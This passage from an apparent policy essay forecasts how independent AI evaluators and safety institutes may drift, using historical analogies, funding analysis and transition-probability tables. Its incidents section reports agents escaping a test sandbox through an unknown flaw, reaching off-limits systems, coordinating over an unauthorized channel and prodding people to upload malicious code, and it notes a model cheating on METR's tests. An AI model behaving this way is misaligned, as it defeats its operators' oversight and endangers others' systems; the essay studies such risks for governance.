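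METR says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it has accepted free access to models and computing credits (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). It depends on the companies mainly for access and people. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI-sharing platform, is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee has also moved to METR.

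On October 15 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to its own employees'. The company says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR will publish the results, and that Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they examine and to be financially and operationally independent of it.

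An embedded team depends on its host for access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a real check, because it is too small and Anthropic can withdraw its authority at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but the comparison is weak on the main point because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

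None of this meets the standard for capture. METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in, published in August, was unflattering to OpenAI, and METR has been open about its own ties, which counts in its favor. But one critical report is limited evidence of how METR would treat a company that has given it inside access.

Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It took no money from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations. It bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. The donors may well want tough evaluations, but their wealth probably depends heavily on the companies' success, so Transluce could lose their donations if share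 prices fell.

Transluce designed its policy to fit AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the members share funders and staff with one another and with the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists gaps in the standard, which overlooks recent employment and pending job offers and lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the evaluations clearly captured, because this is evidence of relationships, not of altered results. Bak-Coleman's strongest point is about future access. Evaluators who want to be invited to test the next model have a reason to soften their criticism of this one, and rules about shareholdings can't remove that incentive.

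The Frontier Model Forum is an industry consortium whose members pay for it and use it to help one another, so it is not an outside check. MLCommons, the consortium that the Council on Foreign Relations article favors for shared equipment, has a much broader membership of chip makers, software companies and universities. In 2024 it released AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots on how often they give harmful answers. It keeps half of its 24,000 test prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them. Because the benchmark tests ordinary chatbots, it needs little special access but reveals little about unreleased models.

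These cases show a gap in the money indicator, which gives a body a point if no funder supplies more than half of its income. A body would earn that point even if five developers jointly controlled it and each supplied a fifth of its income. Coders should therefore count companies as one funder if they can act together. Under this rule, the Frontier Model Forum scores 0 for money. Transluce still scores 1 even if its Anthropic and OpenAI donors count as one funder, because together they supplied 38 percent of its income.

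### Triggers and early signs

Dependence tends to do damage when a company is deciding whether to renew a contract, an access agreement or a legal settlement like the FDA's. The risk also rises when companies can choose who checks them. If a second evaluator offers quicker reviews with fewer questions, the stricter one has to decide whether to loosen its reviews or lose clients. A race to release models makes this worse, because a two-week delay hurts a company more when a rival is about to launch. And once public attention moves elsewhere, as it did from railroad rates in the 1920s, the industry may be the only group still following the body's work.

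The pattern of results can warn of pressure before anyone admits to it. In Gujarat, auditors' pollution readings clustered just below the legal limit. Suppose a developer has promised to delay any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous skills. If 12 of its last 30 models scored between 45 and 50 and only one scored between 50 and 55, that would be a reason to rerun the tests.

Refusals to pay are another strong sign, especially when the members of a self-regulatory organization will fund its routine work but not one particular inquiry, as the accountants did in 2000. A forecaster can also track several things from public documents:

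- the share of income from the industry, counting its employees and major shareholders
- the number of technical staff who joined from a developer, or left for one, in the past two years
- the tests that the body dropped or made easier, and whether a client had recently failed them
- the date of its last published finding that a developer disputed

A long gap since an evaluator's last dispute with a company may be a sign that the evaluator has become less independent, or that the company has improved. The gap is more worrying if other testers are still finding problems in the same models. Staff movement between companies and evaluators is also ambiguous, since an evaluator that hired nobody with industry experience might not know where to look for problems. A sudden change in how often disputes or staff moves occur is more informative than the usual rate.

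### When self-regulation held up

| Arrangement | What a member risked by failing | Who could step in | How it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASD | Fines and expulsion | The SEC | Favored dealers until the SEC forced changes in 1996 |
| Public Oversight Board | Little, since the firms controlled its budget | The SEC, with limited power over the board | Dissolved itself in 2002 |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Almost nothing | Nobody within the program | Accidents fell, but members' pollution improved more slowly |
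| INPO | Higher premiums and rivals' disapproval | The NRC, which could close a plant | Still respected after 47 years |
| UL | Losing a label that buyers wanted | Building inspectors and safety agencies | Still trusted after a complete change of payer |
| Joint Commitment | Bad publicity | Nobody so far | Too early to know |

Self-regulation held up best where failure cost members money and a government agency could step in. INPO also benefited because each member stood to lose heavily from another member's accident. Six cases can't establish a rule, especially since people remember them partly because of how they turned out, but there are other reasons to expect both conditions to help. A penalty gives a company a reason to listen to the self-regulator, and an outside agency gives the self-regulator a reason to stay strict.

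AI developers already share some risk. According to Duball, the break-in at Hugging Face involved one company's agents but set off demands for action against the whole industry. But developers don't yet have to pay for one another's accidents, and one may expect to gain customers when a rival has a scandal. A law that made them share the cost of a major accident, as reactor owners do, would give them a much stronger reason to pressure the most careless developers.

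The missing condition is an agency that can take over. Congress could provide one by writing the accord into law, or by putting the companies' Standards Authority under the SEC or another regulator. Until then, Responsible Care in the 1990s is the closest precedent for the Joint Commitment. Forecasters should expect the signatories to get better at preventing accidents that hurt their own companies, but should not assume they will control other harms any faster than companies that never signed.

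## How fast-rising AI capability changes the forecast

Applying a historical base rate per calendar year means assuming that an institution faces about as many occasions for trouble each year. AI may break that pattern. Suppose, with made-up figures, that each major product an institution examines has a 1 percent chance of starting a dispute that ends the institution's access. An aircraft regulator that certifies two designs a year has about a 2 percent annual risk. An AI institute that examines twelve major models a year has about an 11 percent risk (1 − 0.99^12), even if its legal and political position is no worse.

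Other causes of drift operate at the same pace as before. New ministers want to undo their predecessors' projects, and faster AI progress does not bring elections forward. Historical rates should therefore still predict closure and renaming fairly well, but they are much less reliable for predicting access, publication and whether the tests still work.

### How fast AI is improving

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has one of the best-documented estimates of how fast AI hacking capability is rising. Its staff estimated how long a set of hacking tasks would take a human expert, using timed attempts for over a third of them and experts' guesses for the rest. They then calculated the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this length doubled every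 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. At that rate, 16 minutes would become about 94 minutes a year later.

The institute estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months, down from eight months in its estimate three months earlier. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but the estimate relies on only six tasks of eight hours or more. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

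Some researchers think such figures exaggerate progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The trends imply task lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times those in Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Equal multiples of task length may also not represent equal gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

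Both sides can be right. Their disagreement matters less for testing bodies than for employers, because models that perform well on clearly defined tasks make tests obsolete even if they do office work poorly. A forecaster can use benchmark figures to estimate how long tests will last, but should expect real-world effects, such as accidents and demand from governments, to grow more slowly.

### Budgets and laws

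The table shows how much task lengths would grow during some ordinary periods of government if the 4.7-month doubling held throughout.

| Period | Months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| One American budget year | 12 | 6 times |
| A three-year spending plan | 36 | 200 times |
| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 | More than 300 times |
| Funding period in the House bill for the American center, 2027–2032 | 72 | About 41,000 times |

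The last figure would lengthen a 16-minute task to more than five working years. It is not a prediction, and AISI warns against treating its trend as one. But the bill would authorize the same $20 million in the sixth year as in the first, which makes sense only if the amount of work stays roughly the same.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

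### The aeronautics committee and Sputnik

Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in 1915, with $5,000 a year to study the problems of flight. Unpaid members from the armed forces, government and universities ran it. By the 1950s it had three large laboratories and about 8,000 employees, who tested wing shapes and engines and published the results for aircraft makers to use.

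NACA had already fallen behind once, concentrating on propeller aircraft while Germany and Britain developed jet engines ahead of the United States. Critics noticed, but the committee kept its structure and most of its practices.

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans feared that a rocket that could launch a satellite could also carry a nuclear weapon to their cities. In April 1958, President Eisenhower asked Congress to create a civilian space agency built around NACA, and he signed the law in July. NASA opened on October 1, 1958, less than a year after Sputnik's launch.

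NACA's laboratories and staff moved into NASA, but a single administrator appointed by the president replaced the governing committee. Hugh Dryden, NACA's director, seemed the natural choice, but some members of Congress thought him too cautious about space. Eisenhower picked Keith Glennan, a university president, and Dryden became the deputy. Spending rose from about $90 million in 1958 to nearly $6 billion in 1966. Aircraft research continued, but spaceflight became the main task, so the mandate code is "replaced".

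The government chose NACA over the military services as the core of NASA partly because it was civilian and already had the engineers. An AI institute with the best testers in government could become the core of a new agency for the same reason. Its staff would probably benefit, but the institute might lose its old system of governance.

### The gene-splicing committee

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. That October the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. The NIH's first guidelines, in 1976, banned some experiments and required special laboratories for others. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, though companies generally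 followed them too.

The feared accidents didn't happen. In one test, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into laboratory bacteria and found it far less infectious there than in the virus itself. The NIH began to relax the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed the committee's attention.

The committee took on new work, publicly reviewing proposed trials of human gene therapy. In 1997 the NIH gave up its power to approve those trials and left approval to the Food and Drug Administration. Two years later Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a trial, and investigators learned that researchers elsewhere had failed to promptly report hundreds of serious medical problems. The death drew renewed attention to the committee for several years, but the NIH never took back its power to approve trials. In 2019 the NIH ended the committee's reviews of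 gene therapy trials, renamed it and told it to advise on new biotechnologies in general.

The speed of scientific progress doesn't settle how quickly an oversight body changes. Genetic engineering advanced at least as dramatically as rocketry, yet the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee took 45 years to lose its original role. Sputnik made people more afraid of new rockets, whereas gene splicing came to seem ordinary as uneventful years passed. AI could produce both reactions at once. A government might stop worrying about rude or inaccurate chatbots while becoming more afraid of models that break into networks. It could then drop half of an AI safety institute's work and move the other half to a larger agency.

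### Incidents

Accidents are the most obvious way for rising capability to change an institution. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) calls them *focusing events*, which are sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal the risk of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at nearly the same time. The year after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, Congress passed an oil pollution law, ending a deadlock of more than a decade. The Three Mile Island accident led utilities to found their own inspectorate within months.

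Birkland compared several kinds of disaster and found that many lead to little policy change. Earthquakes changed policy more than hurricanes did because scientists and engineers had already organized around earthquakes and had proposals ready. A disaster's effect on policy therefore depends partly on whether such a group already exists.

The AI incidents of summer 2026 are a useful test. OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute itself all reported cases in which agents went beyond what their operators intended. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) gave Parliament a general account in September. One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment. Agents reached real systems that were off limits to them, and in one case hundreds coordinated over several days through an unauthorized channel. Some tried to get people to act for them, for example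 by uploading malicious code.

These incidents all happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Narayan thought ordinary security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. Unlike with an oil spill, the companies usually knew first and could influence when everyone else found out, which matters for Birkland's theory.

Britain responded by giving work to existing bodies. Narayan pointed to £115 million already committed to two programs, one on AI and biological threats and the other on responding to incidents with AI agents. The Cabinet Office announced in October that the government would look at how companies should report near misses and would consider strengthening its pending cybersecurity bill to cover the risk of agents escaping human oversight. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in *Building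 a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). By early December, no law had given the institute a right to see models.

The main response in Washington was the voluntary September accord. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

So far, the incidents have brought attention, money and extra tasks faster than they have brought powers, so mission creep is the most likely drift after a moderate incident. A much worse one, with deaths or a long blackout, could lead to a new agency that absorbs the institute, as NASA absorbed NACA. Birkland's work suggests that the new agency's design would depend heavily on which bill had already been drafted.

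A testing body can also cause an incident. After causing one, AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and published its findings. It is now tightening limits on internet access during tests. This is sensible, but it may make some tests less realistic. A second incident would give the institute's critics a strong argument for moving its work elsewhere.

### Secrecy

A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker. As models improve, officials gain a legitimate reason to classify results, but they can also use classification to hide results that are merely embarrassing. This makes politicization more likely, mainly because it becomes harder to detect. The American center paused its public reports in June partly over worry about attacks and partly over a dispute about which officials were in charge, and outsiders still can't say how much each mattered.

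Safety institutes can still publish their findings when models have dangerous capabilities. On December 1 the British institute published results for two OpenAI models that can break into a well-defended simulated network. But this was an easy case, because the results supported OpenAI's own rating of the models as "Critical" for cyber risk. A better test would be whether the institute publishes a finding that a company rated its model too low.

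Companies' secrets can have the same effect on nonprofits. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, with access to the model's raw reasoning and a version without safeguards. Because the material was sensitive, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the evaluation, as METR disclosed at the top of the post. An evaluator that worked only on such terms would score 0 for freedom to publish on the independence scale, despite its unusually good access. Deeper access and tighter control over publication will probably arrive together fairly often.

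Secrecy may not keep a capability out of public hands for long. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that models anyone can download were six to ten months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks, and the gap has since narrowed. Officials who classify a closed model's results for years would still be hiding them long after downloadable models could match them.

### What models are worth to the state

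Governments increasingly want to use the models that their institutes test. According to the Cabinet Office, two British pilot projects have already helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems. AISI's staff are well placed to help with such projects, so mission creep is again likely, and I worry about this kind more than about standards work. A government that defends its hospitals with one company's model has a reason not to publicise that model's flaws. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors.

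If AI models become valuable enough, security agencies may take over testing them. President Trump's June order moved in this direction by letting the NSA decide which models are powerful enough for special review. A full takeover would leave the civilian center with little to do.

The problem is harder for institutes outside the United States. The British institute went 17 days without new models, which showed that Washington can ration early access among its allies. Rationing seems more likely as models become more useful for espionage and war, and no British statute can prevent it.

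### Tests that wear out

In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the British institute's simulated attack on a small company network, which was still a demanding test. The institute then spent five months on a harder test, called Zero Energy, with better defenses and no planted weak spot. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards off, solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", wrote Henry de Zoete, the institute's head.

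METR also has trouble measuring the most capable models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Understanding AI notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, by exploiting bugs in the tests or breaking their rules, more often than any public model METR had evaluated on that setup, and its score depended heavily on how METR counted those runs. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

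When AI capability rises fast, we should expect institutes to be hollowed out, even without a hostile minister. If a team takes five months to build a hard test that stays useful for ten, one team can keep up using half its time. If the test stays useful for only two months, the institute needs three teams to avoid gaps. An institute whose budget is fixed for three years can hire the extra teams only by dropping other work, and its independence score will not change. The yearly record should therefore include how many months each main test lasted before a model solved it.

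Safety institutions also depend more on developers when public tests no longer distinguish one model from another. The best remaining evidence then comes from records of how a company uses the model internally, and only the company has those records.

### Can small evaluators use AI to keep up?

Evaluators can use the same tools as everyone else, which is a reason to be more hopeful. In 1833 Britain had four inspectors for thousands of mills, as Narayan recalled in the October speech. An institute with a hundred testers and capable AI agents is much better off than they were. Agents can write new tests, run them overnight and read thousands of pages of results. Running the tests is already cheap, as the Zero Energy costs show.

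METR's roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing and several people have to check suspicious runs that AI has already flagged. METR has skipped some important models for lack of capacity.

AI also seems weakest at designing good tests, the skill evaluators most need from it. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models are improving at this task. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and the models of a year earlier "clearly below" it. Within a year or two, evaluators may well have AI that can design useful tests.

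AI tools should make it less likely that safety institutions are hollowed out by a shortage of staff. But developers will have the same tools, usually earlier and with more computing power. An evaluator would also be relying on models from the companies it checks, which could make it more dependent on the industry. Automation can't give it access to a model that a company or government has withheld, and does little to prevent politicization.

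### Years or decades?

Some people conclude that AI safety institutions will drift within years, so twenty-year forecasts are pointless. There is plenty of recent evidence for this view. The American center has had three names in three years, and the British institute lost and regained early access to new models within one autumn. NACA disappeared within a year after operating for 43 years.

But an institution's legal form tends to change slowly even when the technology changes fast, unless something frightens enough voters at once. Five months after the Hugging Face break-in, neither government had replaced its testing body or passed a law to give it new powers. The gene-splicing committee lasted decades in a field that kept producing surprises.

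Rapid early progress in AI also changes the long-run forecast less than the short-run one. By the earlier estimate, a new American body without a statute has about a 5.1 percent chance of ending each year. If we assume that rapid progress doubles this risk for five years before it returns to normal, the chance of ending within five years rises from about 23 percent to about 40 percent. The chance of surviving twenty years falls only from about 35 percent to about 27 percent.

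Rapid capability gains should change short-term forecasts more than long-term ones, and forecasts of an institution's access, publication and test quality more than forecasts of its survival. They also make yearly scoring too slow for some purposes. A forecaster should rescore an institution immediately after a serious incident, a new secrecy rule, or a model solving the institution's hardest test on the first attempt.

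## Making and scoring a forecast

A forecast needs a fixed list of outcomes, a probability for each and a date. For the British institute and the American center, the dates here are the ends of 2031, 2036 and 2046.

### Five states

At the end of each year, the coder works down the table and assigns the body the first of five states whose test it meets. The thresholds are assumptions, except for the closure test, which Lewis used for American agencies.

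| State | Test at the end of the year |
|---|---|
| Closed or absorbed | The body is gone, or its name, place in government and tasks have all changed |
| Hollowed out | Its technical staff, or the number of models it tests before release, is below half the earlier peak |
| Politically directed | During the year, elected leaders or their appointees forced out its head, or blocked or altered its findings |
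| Working on a changed mandate | The mandate code is widened, narrowed or replaced |
| Independent on its first mandate | The mandate code is kept |

In 2026 the American center counts as politically directed, because officials removed Collin Burns within days and paused the public reports. The British institute is working under a changed mandate, because it now writes standards for the G20. Neither body has much legal protection, so "independent" means only that nobody used their power over it that year.

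Industry capture is not a separate state in the forecast because outsiders can rarely establish that it has happened. Someone forecasting an industry-run body could replace "politically directed" with "directed by its funders".

Britain's Food Standards Agency is a good test of these categories. In 2010, a new government reportedly considered abolishing it but took away its work on food labeling instead (Greasley and Hanretty 2016). A forecaster who had asked only about survival would have recorded no change. When horse meat later turned up in beef ready meals, Parliament's auditors linked the scandal to that reform.

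### Questions that can be settled

A good question passes the *clairvoyance test*: someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what the words mean. "Will the American center lose its independence by 2036?" fails this test. A better version is "Will two national news organizations or an official inquiry report, by March 31, 2037, that an official outside the center blocked or altered one of its findings during 2036?" This question may miss interference that stays secret, but everyone will agree on the answer.

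*2025 in AI predictions* rated Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human as mostly false, but noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. It also includes the programmer Victor Taelin's offer to bet on a definition that is much easier to check, whether an AI could prove theorems in proof-checking software as competently as Taelin.

Even a precisely worded forecast can't be scored if the data disappear. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists some old forecasts that people could still check decades later, such as one from 1980 that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. Open Philanthropy also warns that a government agency may stop collecting a figure reliably before the forecast comes due. This risk is serious for forecasts about AI safety institutions because the institutions often publish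 the data themselves. A question about how many models an institute tests should therefore name a substitute measure, such as the number of evaluations that developers mention in their safety documents.

A forecast also needs a rule for mergers. When Britain closed its Apple and Pear Research Council in 2003, the Horticultural Development Council took over the work. Greasley and Hanretty counted the first as closed and the second as surviving. If the British AI institute merged with another body, the forecaster would have to know in advance which one counts as continuing.

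Questions are also more informative when an easy one is paired with a hard one. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) set two targets in each of five areas of AI, one with about an 80 percent chance of being met and one with about a 20 percent chance. For the British institute, the easy target might be that in 2031 it still tests some models before their release, and the hard one that it has a legal right to do so.

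### What history would have predicted in 2023

The *Brier score* measures how far a forecast was from what happened:

(f − x)²

The score for a forecast is (f − x)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 percent gives a score of 0.25. A forecaster's score over several questions is the average of the individual scores.

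The score can be used to test the historical rates on the past three years. In November 2023, a forecaster could have used Lewis's data on American agencies without a statute to estimate a closure risk of about 5 percent a year. Greasley and Hanretty's estimates imply roughly the same rate for British arm's-length bodies with executive powers. Major changes of mission happened about once every 20 years in the American data, which is also 5 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of either closure or a major change of mission, taken separately, is 1 − 0.95³ over three years, or about 14 percent.

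| Question, November 2023 to December 2026 | Forecast | British institute | Brier score | American center | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed or absorbed? | 14% | No | 0.02 | No | 0.02 |
| Mandate changed? | 14% | Yes | 0.74 | Yes | 0.74 |
| Average | | | 0.38 | | 0.38 |

Forecasts based on historical rates scored well on closure and badly on mandates, and their average score was worse than answering 50 percent to every question. The datasets also had no rate for political direction, so someone relying on them would have had no basis for forecasting the most important change at the American center.

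The closure forecast would still have favored survival even if the forecaster had known who would win the 2024 election. Lewis's estimates for a hostile president and for one-party control would have raised the center's risk of closure over the three years only to about 20 percent. But if a change of name counted as a closure, both bodies would have closed in 2025, and both closure scores would be 0.74.

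Two mandate changes out of two are a reason to raise the historical rate, but not to assume that mandates will keep changing every year or two. At the historical rate, the chance of both changes would be only about 2 percent if they were independent. They weren't fully independent, since both governments moved from "safety" to "security" in the same political climate. The mandate code also covers smaller changes than the American study did.

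### Yearly rates for the two bodies

Every adjusted number in this table is an assumption.

| Chance in a given year of becoming | Starting rate | British institute | American center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed or absorbed | 5%, from history | 4% | 5% |
| Hollowed out | 4%, assumed | 6% | 8% |
| Politically directed | 5%, assumed | 5% | 10% |
| Working on a changed mandate | 5%, from history | 9% | 6% |
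| Independent on its first mandate | 1%, assumed | 1% | 1% |

*Legal basis* needs no adjustment yet, because the closure rate already describes bodies without a statute.

*Funding* lowers the British closure rate by one point. *The Politics of Agency Death* found that British agencies were somewhat safer if they depended less on government appropriations. The institute gets its government money for several years at a time, but it still depends on that money, so a larger reduction would be hard to defend. The American center's small budget adds two points to its chance of being hollowed out.

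*Access* adds one point to the hollowing rate for both bodies because companies and the White House can withhold models. *Capability* adds another point because tests quickly become outdated, but it doesn't change the closure rate.

The American rate for political direction is double the British one because officials have already used their power over the center, and no law stops them from doing so again. The rate for a changed mandate also covers recoveries, because a body that rebuilds its staff or escapes political direction will probably not return to exactly its original job. Recovery looks harder for a center with an acting head.

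If the assumed hollowing rates held for long enough, about three in ten surviving bodies would be hollowed out. Among international economic organizations, about four in ten survivors were "zombies", so these assumptions may be slightly optimistic.

### From one year to twenty

The *transition table* for the British institute gives the chance of moving from any state to any other within a year, calculated from those rates. Each row is a state this year, and each column is a state next year.

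| This year | First mandate | Changed mandate | Directed | Hollowed out | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mandate | 76% | 9% | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| Changed mandate | 1% | 84% | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| Directed | 1% | 9% | 80% | 6% | 4% |
| Hollowed out | 1% | 9% | 5% | 81% | 4% |
| Closed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If 1,000 identical institutes were all working on a changed mandate at the end of 2026, a year later 840 would still be in that state, 10 would be back on their first mandate, 50 would be directed, 60 would be hollowed out and 40 would have closed. In the second year, 84 percent of the 840 would stay in the changed-mandate state (705.6), and 9 percent of the 120 institutes in the other three open states would join them (10.8), for a total of about 716. Total closures would rise to about 78, because 4 percent of the 960 survivors would close.

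A spreadsheet can repeat this calculation twenty times, but there is a shortcut. It treats the sum of the five British rates, 25 percent, as the yearly chance of a shock, after which the institute lands in one of the five states in proportion to the rates, possibly the state it was already in. The chance that the institute has had no shock by 2031, and so is still working on a changed mandate, is 0.75⁵, or 24 percent. The chance that it is still open is 0.96⁵, or 82 percent. Subtracting the first from the second gives a 58 percent chance that it has had at least one shock and survived. In 9/21 of those cases it is working on a changed mandate, which adds 25 percentage points. The total chance that it is working on a changed mandate in 2031 is therefore 49 percent.

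The full forecast applies the same method to each body, using that body's own rates and starting state. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| | First mandate | Changed mandate | Directed | Hollowed out | Closed or absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute, 2031 | 3% | 49% | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| British institute, 2036 | 3% | 32% | 14% | 17% | 34% |
| British institute, 2046 | 2% | 19% | 10% | 13% | 56% |
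| American center, 2031 | 2% | 15% | 41% | 19% | 23% |
| American center, 2036 | 2% | 14% | 26% | 18% | 40% |
| American center, 2046 | 1% | 9% | 14% | 11% | 64% |

The starting state barely affects the 2046 forecast. If the British institute had been politically directed in 2026, none of its 2046 figures would change by more than one point. Current news should therefore affect a five-year forecast much more than a twenty-year one.

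Two simplifications probably bias the results. The table gives hollowed-out bodies the same risk of closure as healthy ones, although American agencies with small budgets closed about three times as often as the rest. It also keeps the closure rate constant, but Carpenter and Lewis found that the rate peaks around year five. If the British rate were 6 percent until 2031, the chance of closure by then would be 27 percent instead of 18. The peak could come later for AI institutes. Carpenter and Lewis expected a later peak for agencies whose work is hard to observe, because politicians take longer to form a view of them.

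### If the rates are wrong

Doubling or halving every rate is a crude test, but it shows how much the forecast depends on the assumptions. A body counts as "working" here if it has its first mandate or a changed one, and is neither directed nor hollowed out.

| | Working: rates halved | As assumed | Doubled | Closed: rates halved | As assumed | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute, 2031 | 70% | 51% | 33% | 10% | 18% | 34% |
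| British institute, 2036 | 53% | 35% | 21% | 18% | 34% | 57% |
| British institute, 2046 | 35% | 21% | 9% | 33% | 56% | 81% |
| American center, 2031 | 12% | 17% | 16% | 12% | 23% | 41% |
| American center, 2036 | 16% | 16% | 10% | 22% | 40% | 65% |
| American center, 2046 | 16% | 10% | 3% | 40% | 64% | 88% |

The British figures vary widely, but the American center's chance of working in 2031 stays between 12 and 17 percent. The center is in a bad state and has to change to get out of it. Faster change gives it more chances to recover but also more chances to close, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

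The most important input depends on the year being forecast. Doubling or halving the closure rate alone moves the chance that the British institute is working in 2046 between 9 and 32 percent, a wider range than any other rate produces. For 2031, the hollowing rate matters just as much, giving a range of 40 to 58 percent against 41 to 57 percent for the closure rate. For a five-year forecast, it therefore makes sense to spend time finding out how many models the institute sees and how early.

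### A watch list

A watch list gives each trigger a date or threshold and records in advance what the forecaster will change if it occurs. This makes it harder to explain away bad news. The adjustments below are assumptions.

| Event | Date or threshold | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Congress writes the American center into law | This Congress ends in early January 2027 | Cut the closure rate from 5% to 2.5% |
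| The American center gets a permanent director | The post will have been vacant for six months in late January 2027 | If named with protection from dismissal, cut the direction rate from 10% to 6% |
| The White House task force on AI reports | Around early February 2027 | If it moves testing to intelligence agencies, double the American hollowing rate |
| The companies' Standards Authority opens | Planned for early 2027 | If companies move early testing there, add 3 points to both hollowing rates |
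| The American center publishes a result that a leading American company disputes | Any time | Update by Bayes' rule |
| The British institute gets a new model late | More than ten working days after American testers, twice in a year | Raise the hollowing rate from 6% to 9% |
| Parliament gives the British institute a right to see models | The law takes effect | Cut the hollowing rate from 6% to 4% |
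| A new leader takes office | A new American president in January 2029; a British election by August 2029 | Raise the direction rate by half for two years |
| The United States enters a major war | Any time | Double the American closure rate while it lasts |

DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, will lead the new task force and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If the 120 days began when the article appeared on October 5, the report is due on February 2. President Trump has also asked a council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks, according to ABC News, so there may soon be two sets of recommendations.

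For the American directorship, a new name alone would be weak evidence, since the previous two appointees didn't last.

The list includes war because Lewis found that American agencies closed at more than twice the usual rate in wartime, when presidents reshuffled the government to mobilize. The AI center might be an exception, since a wartime government would want its testers, but then a military or intelligence agency would most likely absorb it.

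### Updating on one event

Nobody outside the government knows whether officials now approve each of the American center's reports. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that they do at 70 percent, and in 2027 the center publishes a finding that a leading American company disputes. Suppose also that a center that needs approval would publish such a finding in 5 percent of years, and a center that doesn't would do so in 40 percent.

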